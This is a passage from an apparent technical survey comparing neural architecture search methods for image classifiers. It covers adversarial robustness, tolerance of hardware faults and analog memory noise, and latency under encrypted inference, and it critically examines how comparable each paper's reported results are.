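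Undefended networks normally withstand larger perturbations than this. In the NAS-Bench-201 experiments, a search guided by clean accuracy found cells that kept 41% accuracy at 1/255, a perturbation 13 times as large. Either the NASCaps networks were unusually fragile or RoHNAS scaled the pixel values differently. In either case, the 86.07% does not show how the network would perform at 8/255, where its accuracy would probably be close to zero without adversarial training.

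NASCaps is a more informative comparison because it and RoHNAS both cover capsule networks and use the same hardware model. On MNIST, the RoHNAS networks began to lose accuracy at about ten times the attack budget at which the NASCaps networks did. On CIFAR-10, the RoHNAS networks performed much like DeepCaps under weak attacks, though one was more robust to stronger attacks. Scoring candidates at two attack budgets (0.00003 and 0.001) instead of one gave worse results on CIFAR-10.

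The team also replaced NSGA-II with random search. NSGA-II found better trade-offs on CIFAR-10, but random search found the Fashion-MNIST networks with the lowest energy and latency. NSGA-II's uneven advantage is unsurprising with only 210 evaluations and four objectives.

### Comparing designs at the same number of operations

Ning and colleagues used adversarial training. They found their networks, called MSRobNets, with a search that corrects a supernet's bias towards large designs. In a supernet with 44 starting channels, the candidate networks range from 304 million to 1,344 million FLOPs.

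They define the score they want as the robustness of a design after widening it to a target number of FLOPs. Training every widened candidate would take too long, so they trained eight supernets with between 12 and 64 starting channels. Each candidate gets a score from every supernet, which is the average of its clean and robust accuracy. A curve through those scores then gives an estimate for the target. The curve has the form

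$$f(C) = \frac{a}{1 + (C/e^{b})^{c}},$$

where $C$ is the number of FLOPs and the search fits $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately for each candidate. When $c$ is negative, the score rises with $C$ and levels off at $a$.

Ning and colleagues chose this curve from seven options by leaving out one supernet at a time and predicting its scores from the others. The predicted and actual rankings of 200 random designs had an average correlation of 0.92, excluding the smallest supernet, which the curves predicted poorly. For every supernet included in that average, the curve predicted the ranking better than any other single supernet did. These tests show that the curves predict supernet scores well, but not necessarily the results of training each design separately.

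A faster version of the search trains a small predictor on the designs already scored and uses it to select promising new ones. This search scored 600 designs in full and took 1.3 GPU-days. At three minutes per design, scoring alone takes 1.25 GPU-days, so the total excludes the adversarial training of eight supernets for 400 epochs each. A team can reuse those supernets for other targets, but the first search needs far more than 1.3 GPU-days of computation.

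At a target of 2,000 million FLOPs, MSRobNet-2000 had 85.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53.6% under 20-step PGD. In Ning and colleagues' results, it beat RobNet-large, which has about the same number of FLOPs, by seven percentage points in clean accuracy, 4.2 under 20-step PGD and 4.0 under 100-step PGD.

Even that lead over RobNet-large may come from training rather than architecture. The results for RobNet-large are incomplete, which suggests that Ning and colleagues copied them from Guo and colleagues instead of retraining the network. Both groups trained ResNet-18, and its accuracy under 100-step PGD was 45.1% in Guo and colleagues' experiments and 51.5% in Ning and colleagues'. That 6.4-point difference, for the same architecture, is larger than the lead over RobNet-large under the same attack.

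For a fairer test, Ning and colleagues took designs from a single-supernet search, widened them to the same target and trained them in the same way.

| Search | FLOPs (millions) | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Under 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single supernet | 1,571 | 84.9% | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Single supernet, score divided by FLOPs | 1,552 | 84.1% | 52.0% | 51.6% |
| Eight supernets | 1,588 | 85.1% | 53.4% | 53.1% |
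| Single supernet | 2,013 | 85.3% | 53.0% | 52.7% |
| Single supernet, score divided by FLOPs | 2,005 | 85.1% | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| Eight supernets | 2,009 | 85.7% | 53.6% | 53.2% |

Using eight supernets gained at most 0.6 points under attack over the ordinary single-supernet search. Training the MSRobNets with different random seeds gave standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the advantage is small and uncertain. Dividing the score by FLOPs, an obvious way to combine the two objectives, gave the worst results at both targets. Doing so favours designs that are small in the supernet, even though the researchers widen them afterwards.

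The results also show roughly how much extra computation improves robustness. MSRobNet-1000, with 1,018 million FLOPs, reached 52.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Doubling the FLOPs added 0.9 percentage points. MobileNet-V2, a hand-designed network for phones, reached 48.0% with 182 million FLOPs.

The larger MSRobNets were not always better on other datasets. When Ning and colleagues retrained them on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, MSRobNet-1000 had the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD, at 61.6%, compared with 58.8% for MSRobNet-2000 and 57.0% for MSRobNet-1560. A design that suits a given number of operations on CIFAR-10 may therefore be a poor choice for the same number on another task.

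### Several objectives in a gradient-based search

Yue, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced E2RNAS, an extension of DARTS, in *Effective, Efficient and Robust Neural Architecture Search*. They wrote that they knew of no earlier work that optimised accuracy, robustness and resource use together. In 2022, the RoHNAS team wrote that no robust search had yet included hardware efficiency as a joint objective. By then, E2RNAS, MSRobNet and RoCo-NAS had all included parameter or operation counts, but none had modelled a chip.

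A gradient-based search needs a cost that changes smoothly with the architecture, but the number of parameters jumps whenever one operation replaces another. Yue and colleagues use an average instead. If $\alpha_o^{(i,j)}$ is the importance of operation $o$ on the edge from node $i$ to node $j$, and $n_o$ is its number of parameters, the estimated size is

$$\hat{N}(\alpha) = \sum_{(i,j)} \sum_{o} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o^{(i,j)})}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)})}\; n_o.$$

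The fraction converts importances into shares that add up to 1 on each edge. A minimum size stops the search from filling the network with pooling operations and skip connections, which have no parameters.

The 2020 version has two outer objectives, the loss on clean validation images and the estimated size. Robustness influences the search only through the weights, which are trained on images altered by a one-step attack. Ning and colleagues found that one-step adversarial training made the scores from their supernet almost meaningless. Yue and colleagues make this problem less likely by starting each attack from a random point within the perturbation budget.

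The conference version (Yue, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which has the same title, changes the method considerably. Its search has five outer objectives: clean loss, loss on attacked images, parameter count, FLOPs and the ability to recognise images unlike the training data. The search no longer trains the weights on attacked images.

To balance the five objectives, the search computes the gradient of each loss $L_k$ and chooses weights $\gamma_k$ that solve

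$$\min_{\gamma} \Big\| \sum_{k=1}^{5} \gamma_k \nabla_\alpha L_k \Big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \gamma_k \ge 0, \;\; \sum_{k=1}^{5} \gamma_k = 1.$$

A small step against the combined gradient reduces every loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. If it is zero, the objectives conflict and no small change improves them all. The search takes 0.98 GPU-days, compared with 0.6 for DARTS.

Yue and colleagues trained the final networks normally and attacked them with ten-step PGD at a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size. They report a step size of 2.5 times the budget. If they used that step size, every step moves each pixel to one end of its permitted range, which probably makes the attack weaker than usual.

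| Network | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (millions) | Clean accuracy | Under PGD (2/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 3.3 | 539 | 97.4% | 25.7% |
| P-DARTS | 3.4 | 543 | 97.6% | 39.4% |
| E2RNAS-S1 | 2.55 | 425 | 97.1% | 36.4% |
| E2RNAS-S2 | 3.53 | 586 | 97.3% | 42.8% |

E2RNAS-S1 is smaller than DARTS and almost 11 points more accurate under attack. But P-DARTS, a later version of DARTS with no robustness objective, was more accurate under attack than E2RNAS-S1 and only 3.4 points behind E2RNAS-S2. A second set of results appears to include the same E2RNAS-S2 design, with the same number of parameters and FLOPs, but reports 40.3% accuracy under attack instead of 42.8%. Variation between training runs may therefore account for much of E2RNAS-S2's lead over P-DARTS.

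Yue and colleagues also tested a variant that put adversarial training back into the search. The network it found reached 52.4% accuracy under attack, 12 points above the standard version, with 19% fewer FLOPs. Its clean accuracy was still 96.7%, too high for a network with adversarially trained final weights, so the gain seems to come from a better architecture. They rejected the variant because clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a loss that many engineers who care about attacks would accept.

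The gains were less reliable on ImageNet. Under attack, E2RNAS-S2 had 4.7% accuracy, compared with 0.8% for DARTS. The smaller network, E2RNAS-S1, had only 0.7% and also classified clean images less accurately than DARTS.

### Robustness at equal size

A robustness objective can improve robustness simply by selecting larger networks, as happened with RoCo-NAS, which scores candidates on a fixed set of stored adversarial examples. Geraeinejad and colleagues compared it with the same search using only accuracy and FLOPs as objectives. The lightest RoCo-NAS network scored 82.2% on the stored examples, and the lightest from the other search scored 75.8%. However, the leading RoCo-NAS networks were up to eight times as large as those from the other search.

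Geraeinejad and colleagues therefore also compared two networks of similar size. The RoCo-NAS network had 3.13 million parameters and 32.2 million FLOPs, and the other had 3.27 million and 34.2 million. The RoCo-NAS network was more accurate under both PGD (56.6% against 51.0%) and the Carlini–Wagner attack (33.8% against 26.6%), which looks for a very small change that causes an error. This is better evidence that the robustness objective affected more than size, but it comes from only one pair of networks. Geraeinejad and colleagues also call their PGD attack weak, and they give its perturbation budget as 1 without stating the pixel scale.

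Several other methods limit size or computation in similar ways. NADAR and ANAS both restrict operations, and NADAR attaches extra cells to an existing network. Mousavi and colleagues also cite LRNAS, a gradient-based search for lightweight robust networks from 2024, and a 2023 method that uses a supernet in a multi-objective search for tiny robust networks.

### One supernet for many devices

*ProARD*, the staged training method described earlier, trains one supernet instead of distilling a separate network for each device. An engineer can extract a network of the required size from the supernet without retraining.

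Mousavi and colleagues built one supernet from ResNet blocks and another from MobileNet blocks. In the ResNet version, networks can vary in depth, block width and how much each block expands its features internally. The researchers first trained the largest network for 300 epochs with TRADES, then used it as the teacher for the smaller networks that share its weights.

If $S$ is a smaller network, $T$ the teacher and $x+\delta$ an attacked image, the training loss is

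$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{KL}\big(S(x), T(x)\big) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(S(x+\delta), T(x)\big),$$

where KL measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The attack chooses $\delta$ to make the second term as large as possible. In both terms the target is the teacher's prediction for the *clean* image, so the smaller network learns to keep that prediction when an attacker changes the input.

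Each of the three stages lasts 120 epochs. In the ResNet version, the first stage varies only width, the second varies width and depth, and the third varies all three dimensions. The predictor then guides an NSGA-II search for high clean and robust accuracy below a FLOPs limit. On 300 test networks, its typical error for robust accuracy was about 0.7 points, which is small compared with the range across the supernet but could hide the difference between two good networks with the same FLOPs.

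The baseline below is RSLAD, the distillation method from which ProARD takes its loss, applied to one fixed network at a time.

| Dataset and network | Method | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | RSLAD | 23.5 | 86.0% | 52.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | ProARD | 24.9 | 87.0% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | RSLAD | 4.2 | 81.2% | 50.5% |
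| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | ProARD | 5.3 | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | RSLAD | 23.7 | 55.3% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | ProARD | 27.2 | 60.1% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet | RSLAD | 4.3 | 54.9% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet | ProARD | 5.4 | 55.3% | 27.8% |

Mousavi and colleagues claim equal or better accuracy and robustness at the same number of FLOPs. Under PGD, the claim holds on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, where both ProARD networks were slightly less robust than the baseline. The ProARD networks also have more parameters in every case. Still, coming this close to separately trained networks without retraining is useful.

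The claimed saving in training is harder to accept. Mousavi and colleagues report that ProARD uses 60 times less computation than RSLAD for 50 devices. If so, ProARD's whole procedure, which trains for 660 epochs in total, would take less computation than one RSLAD run. The RSLAD figure may include extra computation, such as training a new teacher for every device.

The efficiency metric also suits the aim poorly. Mousavi and colleagues want to serve many different devices, but they measure efficiency in FLOPs because FLOPs do not depend on hardware details. A given FLOP limit therefore yields the same network for every device.

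### Which results are comparable

The table gives one CIFAR-10 network from each method, or two for ProARD. The MSRobNet network comes from the faster, predictor-based search. Attack budgets are in brightness steps out of 255, assuming for RoHNAS that pixel values are between 0 and 1.

| Method | Cost metric | Attack during search | Final training | Final attack | Search compute (GPU-days) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Size |
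|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoHNAS | Modelled energy, latency, memory | PGD, 0.08 | Standard | PGD, probably 0.08 | 83, for three datasets | Not given | 86.1% (probably) | 11.85 MiB |
| MSRobNet-2000-P | FLOPs | FGSM, 8 | Seven-step PGD | 20-step PGD, 8 | 1.3, without supernets | 85.7% | 53.5% | 5.7M parameters |
| E2RNAS-S2 | Parameters, FLOPs | FGSM, 2 | Standard | Ten-step PGD, 2 | 0.98 | 97.3% | 42.8% | 3.5M parameters |
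| RoCo-NAS | FLOPs | Stored examples | Standard | PGD, 1 (scale not given) | 9.5 | Not given | 56.6% | 3.1M parameters |
| ProARD, ResNet | FLOPs | 20-step PGD, 8, then a predictor | Robust distillation | 20-step PGD, 8 | Not given | 87.0% | 54.2% | 24.9M parameters |
| ProARD, MobileNet | FLOPs | 20-step PGD, 8, then a predictor | Robust distillation | 20-step PGD, 8 | Not given | 80.6% | 50.9% | 5.3M parameters |

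Sorting this table by robust accuracy would put RoHNAS first, mainly because its attack was the weakest. It would also put RoCo-NAS above MSRobNet, although the RoCo-NAS network was not adversarially trained and would probably fail almost completely at the larger budget. None of the teams reports AutoAttack results, which would have given the methods a common test.

MSRobNet and the ResNet version of ProARD are the closest to comparable. They use the same dataset, attack and budget. Their FLOPs are probably similar too, since Mousavi and colleagues describe a search with a limit of 2,000, presumably in millions. ProARD is 0.7 points more accurate under attack and has over four times as many parameters. Changing the training recipe can change the same network's accuracy by much more than 0.7 points, so even this comparison does not establish which search found the better architecture.

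Comparisons by one team under one recipe are more reliable, and their results depend on how the team trained its final networks. With standard training and weak attacks, networks from the joint searches scored 6 to 17 points higher than those from the corresponding accuracy-driven searches. With adversarial training or robust distillation and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the gains on CIFAR-10 were much smaller. MSRobNet-1000 beat ResNet-18 by 0.8 points with slightly fewer FLOPs, and ProARD beat RSLAD by 0.4 to 1.6 points. The baselines differ, so these ranges are only a rough guide, but they agree with the NAS-Bench-201 tables, in which a robustness objective added little once every network had adversarial training.

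### Operation counts and running time

Yue and colleagues also timed their networks on a V100S, a data-centre GPU. E2RNAS-S1 has 21% fewer FLOPs than DARTS but took 32% less time, at 19.42 milliseconds compared with 28.64. E2RNAS-S2 has 9% more FLOPs than DARTS but took 4% less time, at 27.49 milliseconds. The FLOP count understated the time savings on this GPU, but it could just as easily overstate them on other hardware.

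This concern applies particularly to robust searches. In the search space that Ning and colleagues share with RobNet, a node may take inputs from any number of earlier nodes, and earlier experiments linked dense connections to robustness. Each additional connection requires the chip to keep another intermediate result until a later node uses it. The cells also rely on separable convolutions, which first filter each channel on its own. For a 3×3 filter, that step sums only nine products per output, which would leave almost half of the CapsAcc grid idle according to the formula in *RoHNAS*.

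NASGuard, an accelerator design from 2021, addresses this problem in hardware. Its designers observed that robust networks found by NAS ran more slowly than hand-designed ones on typical accelerators, largely because their cells split into many parallel branches. They changed how the chip schedules those branches and fetches their data, without changing the networks. A search that included measured latency could instead avoid the branches that a given chip handles badly, provided that the remaining designs were robust enough.

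## Searches for hardware faults, analog noise and encrypted inference

Efficiency has been easier to combine with some other kinds of reliability and security than with resistance to adversarial examples. Several methods search for networks that use little energy on analog chips and tolerate the chips' noise. Others search for networks that run quickly on encrypted data. Searches for networks that tolerate faults in digital hardware only partly combine the two goals, because their objectives may have no explicit term for efficiency.

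### Faulty circuits and memory cells

Radiation, ageing and unstable voltage can corrupt a chip's calculations. Engineers can build three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote of their outputs, but this roughly triples the hardware. A network that tolerates faults on its own needs less of this protection.

Ning, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *FTT-NAS*, searched for such networks using two models of what goes wrong. (Xuefei Ning, the lead author, also led the MSRobNet work.) The first model covers errors in a layer's outputs on an FPGA. An FPGA builds its adders from small memory cells, and a particle strike can flip one of them and leave the adder faulty until the chip reloads its configuration. If a convolution has $c$ input channels and a $k \times k$ kernel, each output is a sum of $ck^2$ products. The chance that an output is wrong is then about

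$$p = p_m \, c k^2,$$

where $p_m$ is the error rate per multiply-accumulate. At $p_m = 10^{-4}$, a 3×3 convolution with 64 input channels gets 5.8% of its outputs wrong, and one with 512 input channels gets 46% wrong. A separable convolution with 64 channels does much better. Its first step sums nine products per output, for an error rate of 0.09%, and its second step sums 64, for a rate of 0.64%. Under this model, using fewer operations per output saves computation and also prevents errors.

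The second model covers weights stored in resistive memory (RRAM), where some cells are permanently stuck. A cell stuck at high resistance sets its weight to zero, and one stuck at low resistance sets it to the largest magnitude the chip can represent. The experiments assume that about 84% of stuck cells have the milder fault, a zero weight. Elsewhere, the paper reports nearly the reverse proportions for a real device. If those proportions are right, the tests were considerably too easy.

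The search uses a supernet and a small recurrent network, called the controller, that proposes candidates. The controller's reward is a weighted average of accuracy without faults and accuracy with randomly injected faults:

$$R = (1-\alpha_r)\,\text{acc}_c + \alpha_r\,\text{acc}_f.$$

The supernet's training loss mixes clean and faulty runs in the same way, which Ning, Ge and colleagues call fault-tolerant training. It resembles adversarial training but needs less computation because the faults are random. Each step takes one pass with faults and one without, while a step of training against seven-step PGD takes eight.

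The table gives CIFAR-10 results for an error rate of $10^{-4}$ per operation and for 8% stuck cells. All the networks had fault-tolerant training.

| Fault and network | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (millions) | Accuracy without faults | Accuracy with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output errors, ResNet-18 | 11.16 | 1,110 | 79.2% | 60.6% |
| Output errors, MobileNet-V2 | 2.30 | 182 | 71.2% | 68.1% |
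| Output errors, F-FTT-Net | 0.65 | 245 | 88.6% | 86.2% |
| Stuck cells, ResNet-18 | 11.16 | 1,110 | 92.0% | 60.8% |
| Stuck cells, MobileNet-V2 | 2.30 | 182 | 86.3% | 35.7% |
| Stuck cells, W-FTT-Net-20 | 2.71 | 919 | 90.8% | 69.6% |
| Stuck cells, W-FTT-Net-40 | 10.78 | 3,655 | 92.1% | 79.3% |

After normal training, ResNet-18 scored 10.0% with output errors and 17.8% with stuck cells. Fault-tolerant training therefore added 43 to 51 points, and replacing ResNet-18 with the smaller searched networks added a further 26 points for output errors and nine for stuck cells. The comparison for output errors is slightly uneven, because the team trained F-FTT-Net at three times the fault rate used for ResNet-18. For each network, they chose the highest of three rates at which it still learned.

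Ning, Ge and colleagues conclude that fault-tolerant training should be part of the search. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including it, because when they left it out of the search, they also left it out of the final training. The search space also accounts for some of the gain. The best of five architectures drawn from it at random reached 64.0% with stuck cells, more than ResNet-18.

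The best design differs between the two kinds of fault. For output errors, the search mostly chose separable and dilated convolutions, which is consistent with the formula. How the cells were connected also mattered. When the team used the same separable convolution throughout F-FTT-Net and five random layouts, the best of the six reached 77.5%, almost nine percentage points below the original F-FTT-Net.

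For stuck cells, the search preferred ordinary convolutions. Ning, Ge and colleagues suspect this is because ordinary 3×3 convolutions have smaller weights. In a small test, those weights averaged 0.036 in magnitude, compared with 0.140 for the channel-by-channel filters in separable convolutions, so a stuck cell would be further from its correct value in a separable layer. Extra size also helped. W-FTT-Net-40 used about four times as many FLOPs as W-FTT-Net-20 and scored ten points higher.

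The reward has no term for efficiency. Efficiency affects the search for networks that tolerate output errors only because computation causes those errors, and it does not affect the search for networks that tolerate stuck cells. *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of the wider field, uses FTT-NAS as its case study of automated design for fault tolerance.

### How analog memory changes the weights

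In-memory computing stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell in a grid called a crossbar. The chip applies the layer's inputs as voltages along the rows, and the current leaving column $j$ is

$$I_j = \sum_i V_i\, G_{ij}.$$

This is one output of a matrix multiplication, computed without moving any weights to a processor. These chips are attractive mainly because they save energy and time, but any error in a conductance changes the network's weights.

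Some errors appear when the chip writes the weights, because identical instructions leave different cells with slightly different conductances. Others develop later. In phase-change memory, conductance drifts downwards according to

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}.$$

If $t_0$ is one second and $\nu$ is 0.05, the conductance falls to 57% of its starting value after a day and 48% after 30 days. If every cell drifted at the same rate, the chip could correct the results by multiplying them all by one number. But $\nu$ varies from cell to cell and depends on the stored value, so the weights also change relative to one another.

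### Putting the noise into the search

NACIM, presented in *Device-Circuit-Architecture Co-Exploration for Computing-in-Memory Neural Accelerators* (Jiang, Lou and colleagues, 2019), was one of the first searches to account for analog noise. It chooses the network, the precision of each layer, the memory device and the circuit. During training, it adds a random Gaussian error to every weight on each forward pass. The NeuroSim simulator estimates latency, energy and chip area, and the reward combines these with accuracy.

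In the main experiment, each cell has 16 current levels between 0 and 16 microamps, with a standard deviation of 0.8 microamps. If the levels are evenly spaced, about half of all cells end up closer to a neighbouring level than to the intended one.

| CIFAR-10 search | Accuracy without variation | Accuracy with variation | Area (mm²) | Energy efficiency (trillion operations per second per watt) |
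|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuantNAS, no noise in training | 84.92% | 8.48% | 3.24 | 5.14 |
| Noise in training, no hardware cost | 74.28% | 72.18% | 2.57 | 4.99 |
| NACIM, most accurate design | 73.88% | 73.45% | 1.97 | 16.3 |

QuantNAS, which ignores device variation, found the network with the highest noise-free accuracy, but that network did worse than random guessing on the simulated chip. The NACIM design lost less than half a point on the chip, though its noise-free accuracy was 11 points lower than QuantNAS's. This contrast overstates the role of the architecture, because QuantNAS also trained its weights without noise.

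NACIM also optimises its two goals in sequence. It first finds an architecture and device that are accurate under noise, then keeps them fixed while adjusting numerical precision and the circuit to make the hardware more efficient. In a larger search space, NACIM was three points more accurate than the baseline, but its energy multiplied by latency was about four times as high.

*NAX* (Negi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) includes both errors and hardware efficiency in one gradient-based search. Its central variable is crossbar size. Each crossbar needs converters to turn its analog currents into digital numbers, and these converters use much of the chip's energy and area. A large crossbar spreads that overhead over more weights, but its longer wires cause larger errors. A layer with few output channels also leaves many of a large crossbar's columns empty. The smallest crossbars, at 16×16,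 were less accurate than medium ones because other electrical effects became more prominent.

Each layer in the supernet has 12 options, which combine three kernel sizes with four crossbar sizes, and can also be removed. A neural network trained to imitate crossbar errors affects the accuracy term, while a lookup table supplies energy and latency. On CIFAR-10, the resulting design was 0.8% more accurate than ResNet-20, and the product of its energy, latency and area was 17% lower. On Tiny ImageNet, the corresponding improvements over ResNet-18 were only 0.2% and 4%.

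Negi and colleagues also ran the search with different cost terms, assuming error-free crossbars. Optimising energy alone gave 0.54 millijoules per image, while optimising energy and latency together gave 0.44, so the energy-only search failed to find the lower-energy design. Comparisons between objectives can therefore partly reflect how well each search happened to work.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Gibbon* that existing whole-chip simulators take about ten minutes to evaluate one network. They therefore trained a recurrent network that takes a description of a network and chip and predicts area, latency, energy and the accuracy lost to the hardware. The most energy-efficient designs they found tended to use large crossbars and convolution layers with even-sized kernels. Even-sized kernels waste less space because crossbar dimensions are usually powers of two.

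The predictor is about 150 times as fast as a simulator and replaces about 95% of the simulations. A search takes seven GPU-hours, compared with about 59 for NACIM and 154 for UAE, which handles device uncertainty more elaborately. The predictor estimates only the accuracy lost to hardware errors, which makes it easier to train because the supernet already estimates accuracy without those errors.

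The results for NACIM, NAX and Gibbon all come from simulation, though NACIM took the size of its noise from measurements of real devices.

### A search tested on a chip

Benmeziane, Lammie and colleagues (2023), in *AnalogNAS*, ran one of their networks on a phase-change memory chip. Their search space contains about 73 billion ResNet-like networks, and their stated objective is

$$\max_{a}\; \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{1 day}}(a)}{\sigma(a)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(a) < T_P, \;\; \text{AVM}(a) < T_{\text{AVM}}.$$

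$\text{Acc}_{\text{1 day}}$ is accuracy one day after the chip stores the weights, and $\sigma$ is how much that accuracy varies between trials. $P$ is the number of parameters. AVM is the accuracy lost between one second and one month, and $T_P$ and $T_{\text{AVM}}$ are limits the user sets.

Taken literally, the ratio gives great weight to consistency. A network with 90% accuracy and a standard deviation of 0.4 points would score 225, while one with 94% and 0.5 points would score 188. But the published algorithm ranks candidates by their predicted one-day accuracy, so the ratio may have had little influence.

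For CIFAR-10, Benmeziane and colleagues trained 1,200 networks with simulated noise and fitted a predictor to the results. An evolutionary search then took 17 minutes. With a limit of 500,000 parameters, it found the network in the right-hand column below.

| | ResNet-32 | AnalogNAS network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 464,432 | 416,960 |
| Convolutional depth | 32 | 17 |
| Accuracy in ordinary digital arithmetic | 94.34% | 94.54% |
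| Accuracy on the chip | 89.55% | 92.07% |
| Simulated time per image | 0.434 ms | 0.108 ms |
| Simulated images per second per watt | 43,957 | 54,502 |

In ordinary arithmetic, the networks were almost equally accurate. On the chip, ResNet-32 lost 4.8 points of accuracy and the AnalogNAS network lost 2.5. The paper's text and results table give slightly different chip accuracies, but the gap between the networks is over two points in both. In simulation, the AnalogNAS network lost 1.8 points over a month, compared with 5.04 for ResNet-32.

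The chip has 64 cores, each with a 256×256 crossbar, and it performed only the matrix multiplications. A connected computer did everything else. The time and energy figures come from a simulation of a different design, with 48 crossbars of 512×512. The experiment therefore confirms the accuracy advantage for one pair of networks, but not the fourfold speed-up.

That speed-up was a by-product, since the objective included neither latency nor energy. The search moved towards shallower, wider networks. Wide layers run quickly on this hardware because a crossbar computes all its columns at once, whereas successive layers have to run in sequence. The same change seems to have improved both drift tolerance and speed.

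Separable convolutions, which many phone networks use, did badly, as they had with stuck cells in FTT-NAS. Requiring more tolerance also lowered accuracy. When Benmeziane and colleagues tightened the limit on monthly loss from 3% to 1%, the accuracy of the chosen network fell from 93.7% to 88.7%.

This line of work is now well established. *Neural architecture search for in-memory computing-based deep learning accelerators* (Krestinskaya, Fouda and colleagues, 2024) reviews it, and three of the AnalogNAS researchers co-wrote the review. *CrossNAS* (2025) and *CIMNAS* (2025) present further searches for this kind of hardware, and *AnalogNAS-Bench* (2025) provides a benchmark.

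### Networks for encrypted inference

Encrypted inference lets a company run its model on a user's data without seeing that data. In two-party computation, a common method, two computers each hold a random-looking share of every number. For example, 5 might be split into 12 and −7, and −7 into 12 and −19. Real protocols use much larger random numbers and wrap them round at a fixed limit.

Addition is easy, because each computer adds its own shares and the totals still sum to the right answer. Multiplying two hidden values takes a short exchange of messages. The difficult step is ReLU, the usual activation function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The first computer holds 12 in both examples above, so it can't determine from its share alone whether to keep the value or replace it with zero. The two computers have to compare their shares without revealing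 them, which takes a much longer protocol, and a network may need this comparison hundreds of thousands of times per image.

A polynomial such as $ax^2 + bx + c$ avoids the comparison because it needs only addition and multiplication. But it can be harder to train with than ReLU, so a designer has to decide where ReLU is worth the overhead.

*PASNet* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a search to choose a network's operations for encrypted inference. The search's loss function includes the latency of the cryptographic operations, just as an ordinary hardware-aware search would include the latency of a convolution. An operation that needs a long exchange of messages raises the loss, so the search keeps it only if it improves accuracy enough to compensate.

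Peng, Zhou and colleagues report that PASNet-A, the lighter of their two networks, classifies encrypted ImageNet images in 63 milliseconds each, with 70.54% accuracy. PASNet-B reaches 78.79% but takes 228 milliseconds, 3.6 times as long. They report that PASNet-A is 147 times as fast as CryptGPU, an earlier system, and that PASNet-B is 40 times as fast, which implies that CryptGPU takes about nine seconds. They also report energy efficiency more than 1,000 times that of CryptGPU. Some of the improvement probably comes from hardware, because they designed PASNet together with an FPGA implementation.

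*PolyMPCNet* (2022) searches for networks with no ReLUs. *DeepReShape* (2023) keeps exact ReLUs but redesigns standard networks to need fewer of them. One of its techniques, ReLU-reuse, cuts the number by a factor of 16.

Two layers with the same number of weights can need very different numbers of ReLUs. A layer with 64 channels needs 65,536 ReLUs on a 32×32 feature map but only 4,096 on an 8×8 map. A search that limits only parameters could therefore choose a network that is very slow under encryption.

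*DeepReShape* also shows why counting ReLUs is not enough to predict delay. Many protocols do the slow cryptography for convolutions before a request arrives, so researchers often leave it out when they measure running time. When requests keep coming, there is no idle time to do this work in advance, and the number of ordinary operations (FLOPs) also affects the delay. *DeepReShape* finds that designers can ignore FLOPs only if no requests are arriving or if special hardware speeds up the cryptography more than 1,000-fold.

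In all these methods, the protocol provides the privacy, and the search only reduces the running time. A PASNet network, for example, is no more private than a slower network run under the same protocol. The search therefore trades off only accuracy and running time, as in ordinary hardware-aware NAS.

### Why these goals combine more easily

These cases support the earlier suggestion that noise tolerance and efficiency are easy to combine because one model of the hardware covers both. This is still an inference, and none of these papers tests it. In NAX, crossbar size determines both errors and energy use. In FTT-NAS, the number of operations determines the error rate for FPGA faults. Encrypted inference extends the idea, because PASNet's search measures the demands of encryption in milliseconds, a unit that also measures efficiency. By contrast, RoHNAS had a detailed model of its accelerator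 but still needed separate attacks to measure robustness.

The in-memory methods share a set of design choices that affect both accuracy and hardware cost. They do not need one simulator to produce both figures, since NAX uses one model for errors and a separate table for costs, and AnalogNAS simulates accuracy and latency with different tools. The stuck-cell search in FTT-NAS has a detailed model of memory faults but no cost term, so a hardware model alone is not enough to make a search optimise both.

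Necessity may matter just as much. A network designed without regard for analog noise can score 8.48%, and the first test on the chip will reveal the problem. Designers can leave security for later because a vulnerable network works well until somebody attacks it.

A lack of contact between research groups explains less here, because one researcher had experience of every part of the problem. Xuefei Ning worked on FTT-NAS, which covers hardware faults; MSRobNet, which covers adversarial robustness under a FLOP limit; and Gibbon, which covers analog errors together with energy and latency. However, none of these projects combined adversarial robustness with measured or simulated hardware efficiency.

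### Noise tolerance is not resistance to attack

Reliability and adversarial robustness are separate properties, and an attack can have a much larger effect than random noise of the same size. Suppose a classifier adds up 3,072 pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about $55\epsilon$. An attacker who chooses every direction can shift it by $3{,}072\epsilon$. Random errors in the weights cancel in much the same way as random pixel changes.

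The preferred network shapes also differ. AnalogNAS moved towards shallow, wide networks, while the adversarial training experiments by Huang, Lu and colleagues favoured deep, narrow ones. Those experiments used much larger networks, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but they do not suggest that one search could replace the other.

Analog noise can also make a network look more robust than it is. An attacker who computes gradients on a noise-free copy may choose changes to the input that work less well on the chip. This protection is weak because the attacker can simulate the noise and average the gradients over many runs.

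Attackers can also cause hardware faults. Ning, Ge and colleagues list malicious memory injection among the possible causes of faults, but their fault models choose the affected values at random. An attacker who can alter particular weights would look for the most damaging ones, so a network that copes with random faults in 8% of its memory cells might still fail when an attacker changes a few carefully chosen bits.

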